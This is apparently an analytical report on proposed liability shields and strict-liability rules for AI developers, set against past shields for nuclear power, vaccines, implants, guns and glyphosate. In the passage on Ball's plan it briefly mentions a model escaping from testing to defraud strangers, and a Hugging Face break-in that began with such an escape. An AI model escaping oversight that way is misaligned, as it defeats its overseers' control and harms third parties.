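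The developers have shown some interest in slowing down together. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, but doubts that the companies should be trusted to police themselves while racing for market share and investors' money. These proposals were about safety, but they suggest that developers would find it easier to stop if their competitors stopped too.

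American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to leave a market together. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a group of Washington, D.C., lawyers broke the law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, although they were free to lobby for higher fees as a group. AI developers could likewise ask Congress together for a liability shield, but an agreement to stop selling until they got one would probably be illegal. The reactor companies of 1957 didn't need such an agreement, because each had its own reasons to stay out of an unproven business. An AI developer has a reason to stay in the market if the others leave, because it would pick up their customers.

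## What liability deals have been proposed for AI developers?

Several bills and academic plans would change how much AI developers can lose in court. Most of the plans that would protect developers are safe harbors, or liability shields for firms that meet stated conduct requirements. None of these shields was law by December 2026. California enacted one of the bills, SB 813, but only after its author dropped the protection from lawsuits.

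Other plans came from outside the legislatures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect developers that accept inspection by private bodies. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) would copy much of the nuclear insurance system. Gabriel Weil would make developers easier to sue and offer them nothing in return. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model state bill published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would do the same.

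| Proposal | What developers would get | What developers would give | Conditions its supporters rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use their products | Public details of each product, kept up to date | A need for AI in professional work |
| Ball's plan (2025) | Immunity when other people misuse their models | Yearly audits by a licensed private body | Competition with China; legal exposure that no firm could bear; a regulator the plan would create |
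| SB 813, first version (California, 2025) | A near-complete defense against injury and property claims | Certification by a private body | A regulator the bill would create |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Immunity for the largest disasters | A published safety plan and test results | None in its text |
| Trout's plan (2024) | A liability cap | Strict liability and compulsory insurance | Limited insurance capacity; a very large possible loss |
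| Weil's plan (2024) | Nothing | Strict liability, and extra damages after near misses | A possible loss too large to insure |
| ARCH Act (model state bill, 2026) | Nothing | Strict liability for catastrophes | Losses that victims can't absorb or insure |
| CLAIM Act (US House draft, 2026) | Nothing | More exposure to suits by third parties | None apparent |

Only Ball argues that developers' legal exposure could outgrow what any firm can earn, and Ball puts no figure on it.

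### Protection for disclosure: the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers mistakes that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it to serve a client. To be immune from suits over those mistakes, a developer would have to do the following:

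- Before deployment, publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limits.
- Publish the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden text it receives before a conversation starts and the guidance given to human raters. The developer could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to explain each removal in writing.
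- Tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and the ways it fails.
- Update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure.

A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its immunity for later harm that the delay caused. Suppose it learned on March 1 that its medical assistant confuses two drugs, and it still hadn't updated its documents by March 31. A patient injured on April 10 because the doctor didn't know about the fault could sue the developer, but a patient injured on March 20 could sue only if the developer had been reckless or had lied.

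Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denied that the bill provides "blanket immunity" and said that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The bill is fairly narrow. The parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot could still sue the developer, because no professional was involved. But the bill would also affect people who are not the professionals' clients. If an engineer relied on a faulty AI calculation and a bridge collapsed, injured drivers could sue the engineer but not the developer.

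According to the bill's findings, unclear liability slows the adoption of AI in medicine, law and finance, whereas Congress acted in 1957 and 1986 because it feared losing the supply of nuclear power and vaccines. The bill names no regulator, so a court would check the model card only after someone was hurt and the developer claimed immunity. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

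### Protection for certification: Ball's plan and SB 813

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and inspect developers against them. Joining would be voluntary, and a private body would audit each member once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer over harm that other people did by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could also withdraw the certificate, and the commission could revoke the license of a private body that ignored violations.

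Ball gives several reasons for keeping claims over AI misuse out of the courts. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy as the phone network. Courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, but that limit may not protect a company that sells intelligence, because people use intelligence for almost everything. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

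The phone comparison has a weakness. A phone company doesn't make callers better at fraud and can't easily tell which calls are fraudulent, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people who make them. Ball says only the developer can take primary responsibility for these two tasks. A court could reasonably ask whether the developer did them well, though Ball would leave that to the private inspectors.

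Ball also argues that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently. Roughly half of what courts award goes to lawyers and other costs, while the vaccine compensation program delivers an estimated 85% to the injured. But Congress funded that program with a tax on each dose, and Ball's outline includes no compensation fund. If a criminal used a certified model to do $100 million of damage, the victims might keep $50 million from a successful suit against the developer, or $85 million from a program like the one for vaccines. Under Ball's plan, they would get only what the criminal could pay.

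Ball's proposed safe harbor covered only misuse. Ball wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped from testing and began defrauding strangers. The Hugging Face break-in began with such an escape, so the safe harbor would not have covered it.

Ball's argument is closer than the other writers' to the one reactor companies made in 1957. In the 1980s, businesses from vaccine makers to day-care centers found insurance unaffordable or unavailable, which Ball blames on unpredictable courts. Ball warns that one bad ruling could set American AI back by far more than a month in its race with China. So far the industry has handled its legal losses better than this warning suggests. Anthropic kept growing after its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, though no court has yet made a frontier developer pay for a catastrophe that a user caused.

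Fathom, the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored California's SB 813, which started from a similar idea. State senator Jerry McNerney's first version would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. This protection went well beyond Ball's plan because it covered the product's own failures and applied even to reckless developers.

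The proposal would also have protected businesses that used a certified product. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would not be able to sue the company or the developer. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it expected to be one of only a handful of organizations that would qualify as certifiers.

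Trade groups for the companies that would have received near-total immunity opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care," and the technology group TechNet preferred existing standards organizations. The immunity was apparently not enough to persuade the trade groups to accept a new certifier.

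McNerney then weakened the shield. By May 2025 the bill gave a certified developer only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume the developer had been careful until the plaintiff produced evidence that it hadn't. This protected developers much less, because a plaintiff who alleges carelessness normally has to prove it anyway.

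A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed the bill's provisions, which no longer included a liability shield. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire an inspector, and it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. The Consumer Attorneys had pointed out in 2025 that a company could already use its compliance with good standards as evidence, so the law gives developers little new protection.

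### Protection from the worst disasters: SB 3444

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability only for very large harms. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on its tests.

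Under SB 3444, if a carelessly released model had helped someone seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, all of them could have sued the developer, but if the weapon had injured 100, none could have. Price-Anderson's cap does the reverse, because the nuclear industry pays for losses up to the cap but not above it. SB 3444 had no cap, compensation fund or insurance requirement, so victims of the largest disasters would have had no claim against a merely careless developer, and the bill gave them no other way to be compensated.

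The developer would have written its own safety protocol. The bill listed the subjects the protocol had to cover, including "whether and how" the developer used outside testers, but set no minimum standard, so a developer could have answered that it used none. To qualify for the shield, the developer also had to follow the protocol before releasing the model. The bill didn't clearly make the shield depend on following the protocol after release, when the developer would be monitoring how people used the model.

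A developer with such a protocol could also have qualified by accepting the EU's safety requirements for AI models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Testing would have given the government useful access to the models. But as with the rest of the bill, the developer would have kept its immunity even if the tests found problems, unless releasing the model anyway was reckless.

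Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," which overstates its scope, since the bill gave no protection for ordinary injuries or reckless conduct. According to Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, 90% of people the group had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The question, as Wisor described it, didn't mention what companies would do in return, so support for an actual deal might be higher.

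The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists no floor vote. That July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits. It gives injured people no new way to sue, according to Legal Examiner, but it largely mirrors California's SB 53, which has no liability shield. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

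### Trout's nuclear model

Trout's plan has most of Price-Anderson's features. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences," events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable to the victims, up to a cap, whether or not it had been careless. It would also have to carry insurance for that liability.

Each part of the deal helps the others work. Making only one company liable lets insurers sell it a larger policy. Suppose insurers will risk $20 billion on one accident. If victims could sue the developer, its cloud provider and two of its customers, insurers might sell each company $5 billion of cover, since one accident could trigger all four policies. If victims could sue only the developer, insurers could sell it a single policy for the full $20 billion. The cap keeps the premium affordable, and Trout argues that victims lose nothing if lawmakers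 set the cap well above what the developer could pay.

Compulsory insurance is a way to handle developers that couldn't pay a large judgment or don't expect one. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A large yearly premium would make such a developer pay for the risk now. Trout also expects insurers to monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, as American nuclear insurers have done.

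Congress used the 1957 cap to persuade companies to build reactors. Trout would use a cap to persuade insurers to take part, and then rely on the insurers to make developers more careful. The plan assumes a very large possible loss and limited insurance capacity, but it doesn't depend on developers threatening to leave the industry.

However, an industry eager to stay also has little reason to agree. A developer would have to pay premiums and give up the defense that it took reasonable care, in exchange for a cap on a judgment it may not expect to face. Congress would probably have to impose the plan over developers' objections, which makes it closer to regulation than a bargain.

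In 2024, Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful. Anthropic alone has since accumulated about $249 billion in cash. It could now pay more than $200 billion, so under Trout's own rule, the cap should be higher. Trout later estimated that insurers could cover only about a tenth of $200 billion. A shared industry fund or the government would have to supply the rest.

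In a companion paper from 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed making the government the insurer of last resort for disasters too large for private insurers. Each developer would have to buy a government indemnity, priced by how dangerous experts thought its work was. If the experts put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the fee would be $1 billion a year. A developer that convinced them it had halved the risk would save $500 million a year. The fee would therefore give developers a reason to prevent disasters even though they could never pay for the damages.

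The fee would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates. If some put the chance at one in 10,000 and others at one in 100, the fee could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. Trout would survey many experts, including the developers' own, and use a scoring method that rewards honest answers. That could reveal what the experts believe, but they could still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

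### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that courts can't enforce damages awards for the worst disasters. Weil's first proposal is to make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI. Under ordinary negligence rules, a developer that followed the best available practice could release a dangerous model and leave strangers to bear the remaining risk. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent better practices or delay the release.

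But strict liability can't deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody alive to sue. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the plaintiff's own loss, when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected harm of $1 billion, and a one-in-100 chance of a $10 million accident with the same cause. If the court would add $100 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for the larger risk.

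Weil's plan would drastically change American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's loss would be constitutional, and the award in this example would be 10,000 times the loss. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. But the plan has the advantage over ordinary lawsuits of making a developer pay before a disaster, while it still has money.

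A state that passed the ARCH Act would classify developing, training and releasing frontier models as an "abnormally dangerous activity," the legal category that includes blasting with dynamite. Developers would then be strictly liable if their models caused 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

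The ARCH Act's thresholds are close to those of SB 3444, but its effect on liability is almost the opposite. If someone used a carefully tested model to kill 100 people with a biological weapon, SB 3444 would have blocked the families' suits against the developer, while the ARCH Act would let them win without proving that the developer had been careless. The ARCH Act also doesn't require the deaths to come from one event, so a hundred suicides in a year could count if plaintiffs proved that one developer's models had caused them.

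Under the Act, victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer that had helped create the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Hospitals and software companies that only used the model would not be liable under the Act, although people could still sue them under other laws. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to these users.

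The Future of Life Institute's proposal would direct liability to developers much as Price-Anderson directs it to reactor operators, but with no cap. It leaves out the insurance requirement central to Trout's plan. If a disaster cost more than the developer owned, victims might recover no more money despite having a stronger claim.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the House oversight bill, which leaves ordinary lawsuits in place. Together the two bills would increase both regulation and liability for developers, whereas the nuclear and vaccine laws reduced liability partly to make regulation acceptable.

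### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Anthropic has rejected this kind of trade. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that obeying a federal AI law should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also asked Congress not to preempt common-law claims, which include most injury suits. This position conflicts with bills like the RISE Act, SB 3444 and the early versions of SB 813. Dario Amodei has since said much the same about new AI laws. But supporting liability for carelessness doesn't commit Anthropic to the strict liability in the ARCH Act. Anthropic also has so much cash that it can afford exposure to lawsuits more easily than a smaller rival can.

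OpenAI's position is less clear. It backed SB 3444 in the spring, then supported SB 315. Forkast reported that OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and three other California AI bills on September 9. SB 813 no longer had a liability shield by then, so OpenAI was evidently willing to accept some oversight without protection from lawsuits. It may still want that protection, since endorsing a bill without a shield is different from opposing shields, as Anthropic does.

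### Does a shield buy safety or give it away?

Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and supporters of safe harbors argue that protection from liability gives developers a reason to open up to inspectors. It may also make them more willing to look for faults, which they might otherwise avoid because a plaintiff can demand a company's internal findings and show them to a jury. Academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 also argued that independent specialists could revise safety standards faster than a government agency.

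The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the original bill would have the opposite effect, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier required. A business using the product might avoid investigating a danger so that nobody could later show it had caused harm intentionally. Like Weil, the committee worried that certifiers would compete by being lenient. Three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. Under the original bill, the victims' families couldn't sue the developer even if the certifier had already started to withdraw its approval.

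Ball's plan addresses part of this, because a developer loses the shield if it is reckless or grossly negligent, and a careless certifier can lose its license. Ball also thinks lawsuits already give developers a poor incentive. Very few cases reach trial, juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and neither judges nor juries know much about AI. A developer that can't predict what a court will call careful may not know which precautions to take.

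Which side is right depends partly on how often plaintiffs would win. Suppose a certifier requires $100 million of precautions, and another $50 million would prevent $200 million of expected harm. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm would spend the extra $50 million, but a certified developer with full immunity would not, so the shield would increase expected harm by $200 million. But if plaintiffs could prove the developer's responsibility for only 10% of the harm, the extra precaution would save it just $20 million in damages. Even without a shield, the developer would then skip the extra precaution, and it might also skip some of the $100 million of precautions that the certifier would have required.

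This favors Ball's narrower shield over the original SB 813. Misuse cases are often hard to win because a criminal's decision comes between the developer and the victim, so shielding developers from them removes less deterrence. The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent when a model causes harm by itself, because the developer's responsibility is usually easier to show.

Governments may be able to get safety information from AI developers without granting them immunity. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws without the liability shields proposed in the RISE Act or SB 3444. However, legislators can only require the information they think to ask for, and a developer that fears lawsuits may still avoid writing down its engineers' doubts. Aviation law addresses a similar problem with a narrower protection, which keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident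 reports out of damages suits. Plaintiffs can still use the investigators' factual findings, and airlines remain liable for crashes. Congress could protect AI incident reports in the same way and let victims sue with other evidence.

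## Can an industry win a liability shield without these conditions?

Several American industries have won liability shields while meeting only some of the five conditions, and two won with very few of them. People study the nuclear and vaccine laws because Congress made a deal in both cases, so those laws can't show whether Congress would have made one with a condition missing, or how often an industry meets the conditions and gets no shield. Other shields, and at least one failed attempt to win one, are a better test.

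### Suppliers that earned little from implants

Suppliers of plastics and other raw materials for medical implants were in much the same position as the vaccine makers. DuPont supplied Teflon to Vitek, which made jaw implants. After hundreds of lawsuits, Vitek declared bankruptcy in 1990, and the plaintiffs' lawyers turned to DuPont. DuPont spent $8 million a year for five years defending itself and stopped supplying materials for implants in 1994, according to *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a page by Medmarc, which insures device makers.

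Congress gave these suppliers a shield in the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Congress found that implants were an "extremely small portion" of the market for the materials, and that suppliers had stopped selling even though courts had "very rarely" held them liable. President Bill Clinton's *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) said that courts had never done so, and that suppliers feared legal defense would cost far more than they earned from the sales. A company in that position is better off leaving the market even if it expects to win every case, so nobody needed to estimate a worst loss.

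The shield also seemed to take little from injured patients, who could still sue the company that made the implant. A supplier remains liable if it made or sold the implant, or if its material didn't meet the agreed specifications. But if the implant's maker is bankrupt, as Vitek was, a patient may collect nothing unless the supplier was negligent. Congress created no compensation fund and didn't require suppliers to start selling again. A year later, device makers had seen only a modest improvement in supply, according to Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*.

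Ordinary politics helped too. At a U.S. House hearing, one supporter called the bill a "small, yet vital piece" of a wider effort to limit lawsuits. Clinton had vetoed a broader bill in 1996. He supported the aim of its biomaterials provisions but objected to their wording, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1998). The suppliers got their shield once Congress separated it from the broader bill and rewrote it.

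### Terrorism and pandemics

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers dropped terrorism from their policies. Companies that sold bomb detectors and similar products risked ruinous lawsuits if their products failed to stop an attack. Congress responded in 2002 with the SAFETY Act, which lets companies apply to the Department of Homeland Security for liability protection. For each product, the department considers whether the company's possible liability is extremely large or impossible to quantify, and whether the company would probably withhold the product without protection.

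An approved company must carry as much insurance as the department requires, and it owes victims of a terrorist attack no more than that amount. If the department required $100 million of insurance and the company's share of the harm was $1 billion, victims could collect only $100 million from the company. Certification, a higher level of approval, can defeat the claims entirely unless the company committed fraud or willful misconduct in its application.

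Courts have barely tested the law. In 2017, a gunman in MGM Resorts' Las Vegas hotel fired on a concert crowd. MGM invoked the law because a security company at the concert had been certified, but it settled with the victims for $800 million before any court decided whether the law applied.

The PREP Act of 2005, passed amid fears of a bird flu pandemic, lets the health secretary shield companies that make or distribute vaccines, drugs and other products for a public health emergency. Injured people can sue only over death or serious injury from willful misconduct. Otherwise they must apply to a federal compensation fund. The secretary used this power for COVID-19 in March 2020.

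The COVID-19 vaccines were an exception to the pattern of thin earnings. Pfizer took in about $37 billion from its vaccine in 2021. But in mid-2020 nobody knew whether the vaccines would work or what side effects might appear years later, and an AstraZeneca executive told Reuters that the company couldn't take that risk without legal protection. The government wanted hundreds of millions of doses as soon as possible, so R, its loss from going without the product, was very large. Congress had already passed a liability shield 15 years earlier, so the government didn't have to negotiate a new one during the emergency.

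Injured people get much less from this arrangement than from the 1986 vaccine program. They have only one year to apply and can't appeal to a court. By 2025 they had filed more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims, and the fund had paid fewer than 100.

### Online platforms and gun makers

Prodigy, an early online service, deleted offensive messages from its bulletin boards. In 1995 a New York court ruled that this made Prodigy a publisher, legally responsible for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. Another court had already protected CompuServe, a rival that didn't screen its messages. An online service could therefore reduce its legal risk by ignoring what its users wrote.

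Congress reversed the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. The House approved the proposal 420 to 4. Congress hadn't seen insurers withdraw or anyone estimate a worst loss, and it wasn't responding to a threat by the leading services to close. It also didn't want a regulator, and it wrote into the law a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation."

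Members of Congress thought this shield would make companies more careful, because a service could now remove harmful posts without becoming liable for the rest. In terms of the earlier test, they expected C, the harm and expense of granting the shield, to be close to zero or even negative. Someone defamed by a post could still sue its author. Congress asked for almost nothing in return, though since 1998 it has required services to tell customers that parental-control tools exist.

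Before gun makers won their liability shield, one of them tried to bargain for relief from lawsuits. Starting in 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued the industry over the costs of gun violence. In March 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration to add locks, restrict its dealers and develop guns that only their owners could fire. In return, several governments would drop the company from their suits. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and in 2001 its British parent, which had paid $112.5 million for it in 1987, sold it for $15 million.

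Four years later, Congress protected the whole industry without most of those concessions. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes others commit with their guns. Plaintiffs can still sue over some defects, or when a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. The act also required dealers to include a lock or other safety device with most handguns. It didn't give any agency power over gun design, and Congress had long barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns.

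Supporters made some argument about supply, warning that lawsuits could bankrupt companies that armed the military. But courts had already dismissed many of the cities' suits. The industry's main advantages were probably the National Rifle Association, a large number of gun owners who voted on the issue, and the easily explained principle that the criminal, not the manufacturer, should pay for a crime.

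### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in most versions of Roundup, is the most recent case, and it meets more of the five conditions. The German company Bayer acquired Roundup when it bought Monsanto in 2018. About 200,000 people have made claims against Bayer over Roundup, most saying the product gave them cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers that unlikely, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

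AgWeb's *Roundup at a Crossroads* reports that Bayer had paid more than $10 billion in settlements by the spring of 2025 and that its spokeswoman called Roundup "a low margin product." *What Happens if Bayer Pulls Roundup?*, by the advocacy group Farm Action, puts Bayer's US glyphosate sales at roughly $2.8 billion in 2024. Spread over the seven years since Bayer bought Monsanto, the settlements cost about $1.4 billion a year, or half of those sales, a larger share than the 30% to 40% that Lederle's president described for the DTP vaccine.

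Bayer explicitly threatened to exit, warning US lawmakers that it could stop selling Roundup without stronger legal protection (Burger and Pierson, 2025, *Bayer renews bid for US Supreme Court to curb glyphosate cases*). In August 2025, its chief executive, Bill Anderson, said that Bayer would have to stop producing glyphosate "unless something changes" (Burger and Weiss, 2025, *Bayer CEO*).

Farm Action called the threat a lobbying strategy, since Bayer would be giving up a large business and farmers could still buy imported glyphosate. But Anderson said Bayer was barely breaking even on glyphosate and that litigation often pushed it into a loss, according to RFD-TV's *Bayer is nearing the end of the road for glyphosate, executives say*. Bayer replaced glyphosate in its home garden products, where most of the claims came from. It said in spring 2025 that it would decide about the rest within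 months, but more than a year later it was still selling to farmers, so the threat to leave the farm market was at least less urgent than it sounded.

Bayer lobbied about ten state legislatures for legal protection in 2025, and North Dakota, Georgia and Kentucky have passed laws shielding it from suits over missing warnings. It also appealed to the US Supreme Court, and the Trump administration supported the appeal in December 2025, as Farm Policy News' *Trump Admin Backs Bayer’s Bid to Limit Roundup Lawsuits* (2025) reported.

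President Trump issued *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (Federal Register, 2026) on February 18, 2026, under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense. The executive order covers glyphosate and an ingredient used to make it. Trump found that the country had only one domestic producer and that losing it would "gravely threaten American national security." No president has made a comparable finding about an AI company's models.

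The order also forbids the agriculture secretary from putting a producer's "corporate viability" at risk. It requires producers to comply and grants them all the immunity available under section 707 of the Act. That immunity may give them little protection against cancer claims, because section 707 may not cover suits by people a product has injured, and an executive order can't broaden the statute.

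Bayer won its most important protection on June 25, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that federal law preempts suits claiming that Roundup's label should have warned of cancer. In 1972, Congress barred states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not add one without the agency's permission. A Missouri jury that awarded damages over the missing warning was therefore imposing a different requirement.

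Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied in dissent that federal law already required adequate warnings, so the jury was enforcing the same duty. Nearly every other court to consider the question had agreed. The majority relied on the wording of the pesticide law and the EPA's decisions, and did not rely on the exit threat or the executive order.

The shield is only partial, because plaintiffs can still argue that Roundup's design is defective (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Bayer a shield against 200,000 Roundup cancer suits*). In October, Bayer won the first trial after the ruling, on claims of defective design, negligence and fraud. It still went ahead with a settlement it had proposed in February. On November 20 a Missouri judge approved payments of up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years, although an appeal from the plaintiffs' side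 was still possible (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). Average awards will range from $10,000 to $165,000. Bayer chose to make this settlement, and the shield did not require it.

### How the cases compare

The scores below are rough. "Partly" means that the condition was present in a weaker form or that only the industry vouched for it.

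| Shield | Insurers refused | Worst loss estimated | Earnings small beside exposure | Declared need | Strong regulator | New duties or compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Required insurance and a public indemnity |
| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tax on each dose, compensation program, recall power |
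| Implant materials, 1998 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, over implant makers | None |
| Antiterrorism products, 2002 | Yes | Partly | Varies by product | Yes | Yes | Federal review and required insurance |
| COVID-19 products, under the 2005 Act | Unclear | No | No for the leading vaccines | Yes | Yes | Public compensation fund |
| Online platforms, 1996 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Almost none |
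| Gun makers, 2005 | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly | No | Safety devices with handguns |
| Glyphosate, 2026 | No | Partly | Yes, by Bayer's account | Yes | Yes | None, though EPA rules continue |

None of the five conditions is strictly necessary. A declared need comes closest, since every industry had at least some claim to one. A worst-case estimate seems the least important, perhaps because Congress needs a figure mainly when it sets a cap or promises public money. Section 230 and the gun law have no cap, so Congress didn't have to choose a figure.

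The regulator column better predicts how much protection the public has left. Implant suppliers and Bayer took on no new duties, but federal agencies were already reviewing implants and pesticides. Online platforms and gun makers also gave up very little, and no agency reviewed their products for safety.

All of these industries won shields, however, so the table shares part of the original pair's weakness. Cigarette companies tried to limit their liability and failed. In 1997 they offered to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation of nicotine in return for limits on lawsuits. The Senate made the terms harsher, the companies withdrew their support, and the bill died in 1998. Nobody thought the country needed cigarettes, and the companies couldn't credibly threaten to stop selling them. They offered far more than the gun makers ever gave and got no shield from Congress,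 which suggests that an industry's political support can matter more than what it offers in return.

### Which route could AI developers take?

Frontier developers don't look much like the implant suppliers. DuPont's $8 million a year in defense costs would equal about one hour of Anthropic's sales. A small company whose open model ends up inside someone else's medical product is more like those suppliers, since it may earn almost nothing from that use and still have to pay to defend itself.

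Some AI products might qualify for the existing liability shield under the SAFETY Act. The cybersecurity company FireEye obtained certification under the Act in 2015, so a developer could apply to certify a model that defends networks. The developer would have to submit the model for review and carry insurance, and the shield would apply only after an act of terrorism. Congress could also follow the PREP Act and let an official activate a temporary shield for AI products during an emergency such as a major cyberattack. Either approach could meet a specific government need without protecting chatbots from ordinary suits.

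Section 230 probably gives developers little help. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote it, have said that it doesn't cover what a chatbot writes, because the company's own system produces the words. The gun makers' law is closer to some proposals for AI. Like that law, Ball's plan would protect a company when someone else misuses its product, although it would require inspections that gun makers don't face.

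AI developers don't have a bloc of supportive voters, as gun makers do, but they do have money. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors and executives, raised more than $100 million in 2025. That money would probably help more in passing a technical clause that few people notice than in winning an open vote to stop families from suing. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against freezing state AI laws shows how badly a conspicuous proposal can fail.

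Preemption is therefore the most plausible route. Developers already want one national set of rules instead of many state ones, and several AI bills would preempt state law to some degree. The pesticide law shows how such a clause can become a liability shield. Congress barred additional state "requirements" without mentioning lawsuits, and courts later decided that a jury's award can count as a requirement. The same reasoning had already blocked many medical device suits in 2008. A company can win this kind of shield without showing that it can't buy insurance or would leave the market without it.

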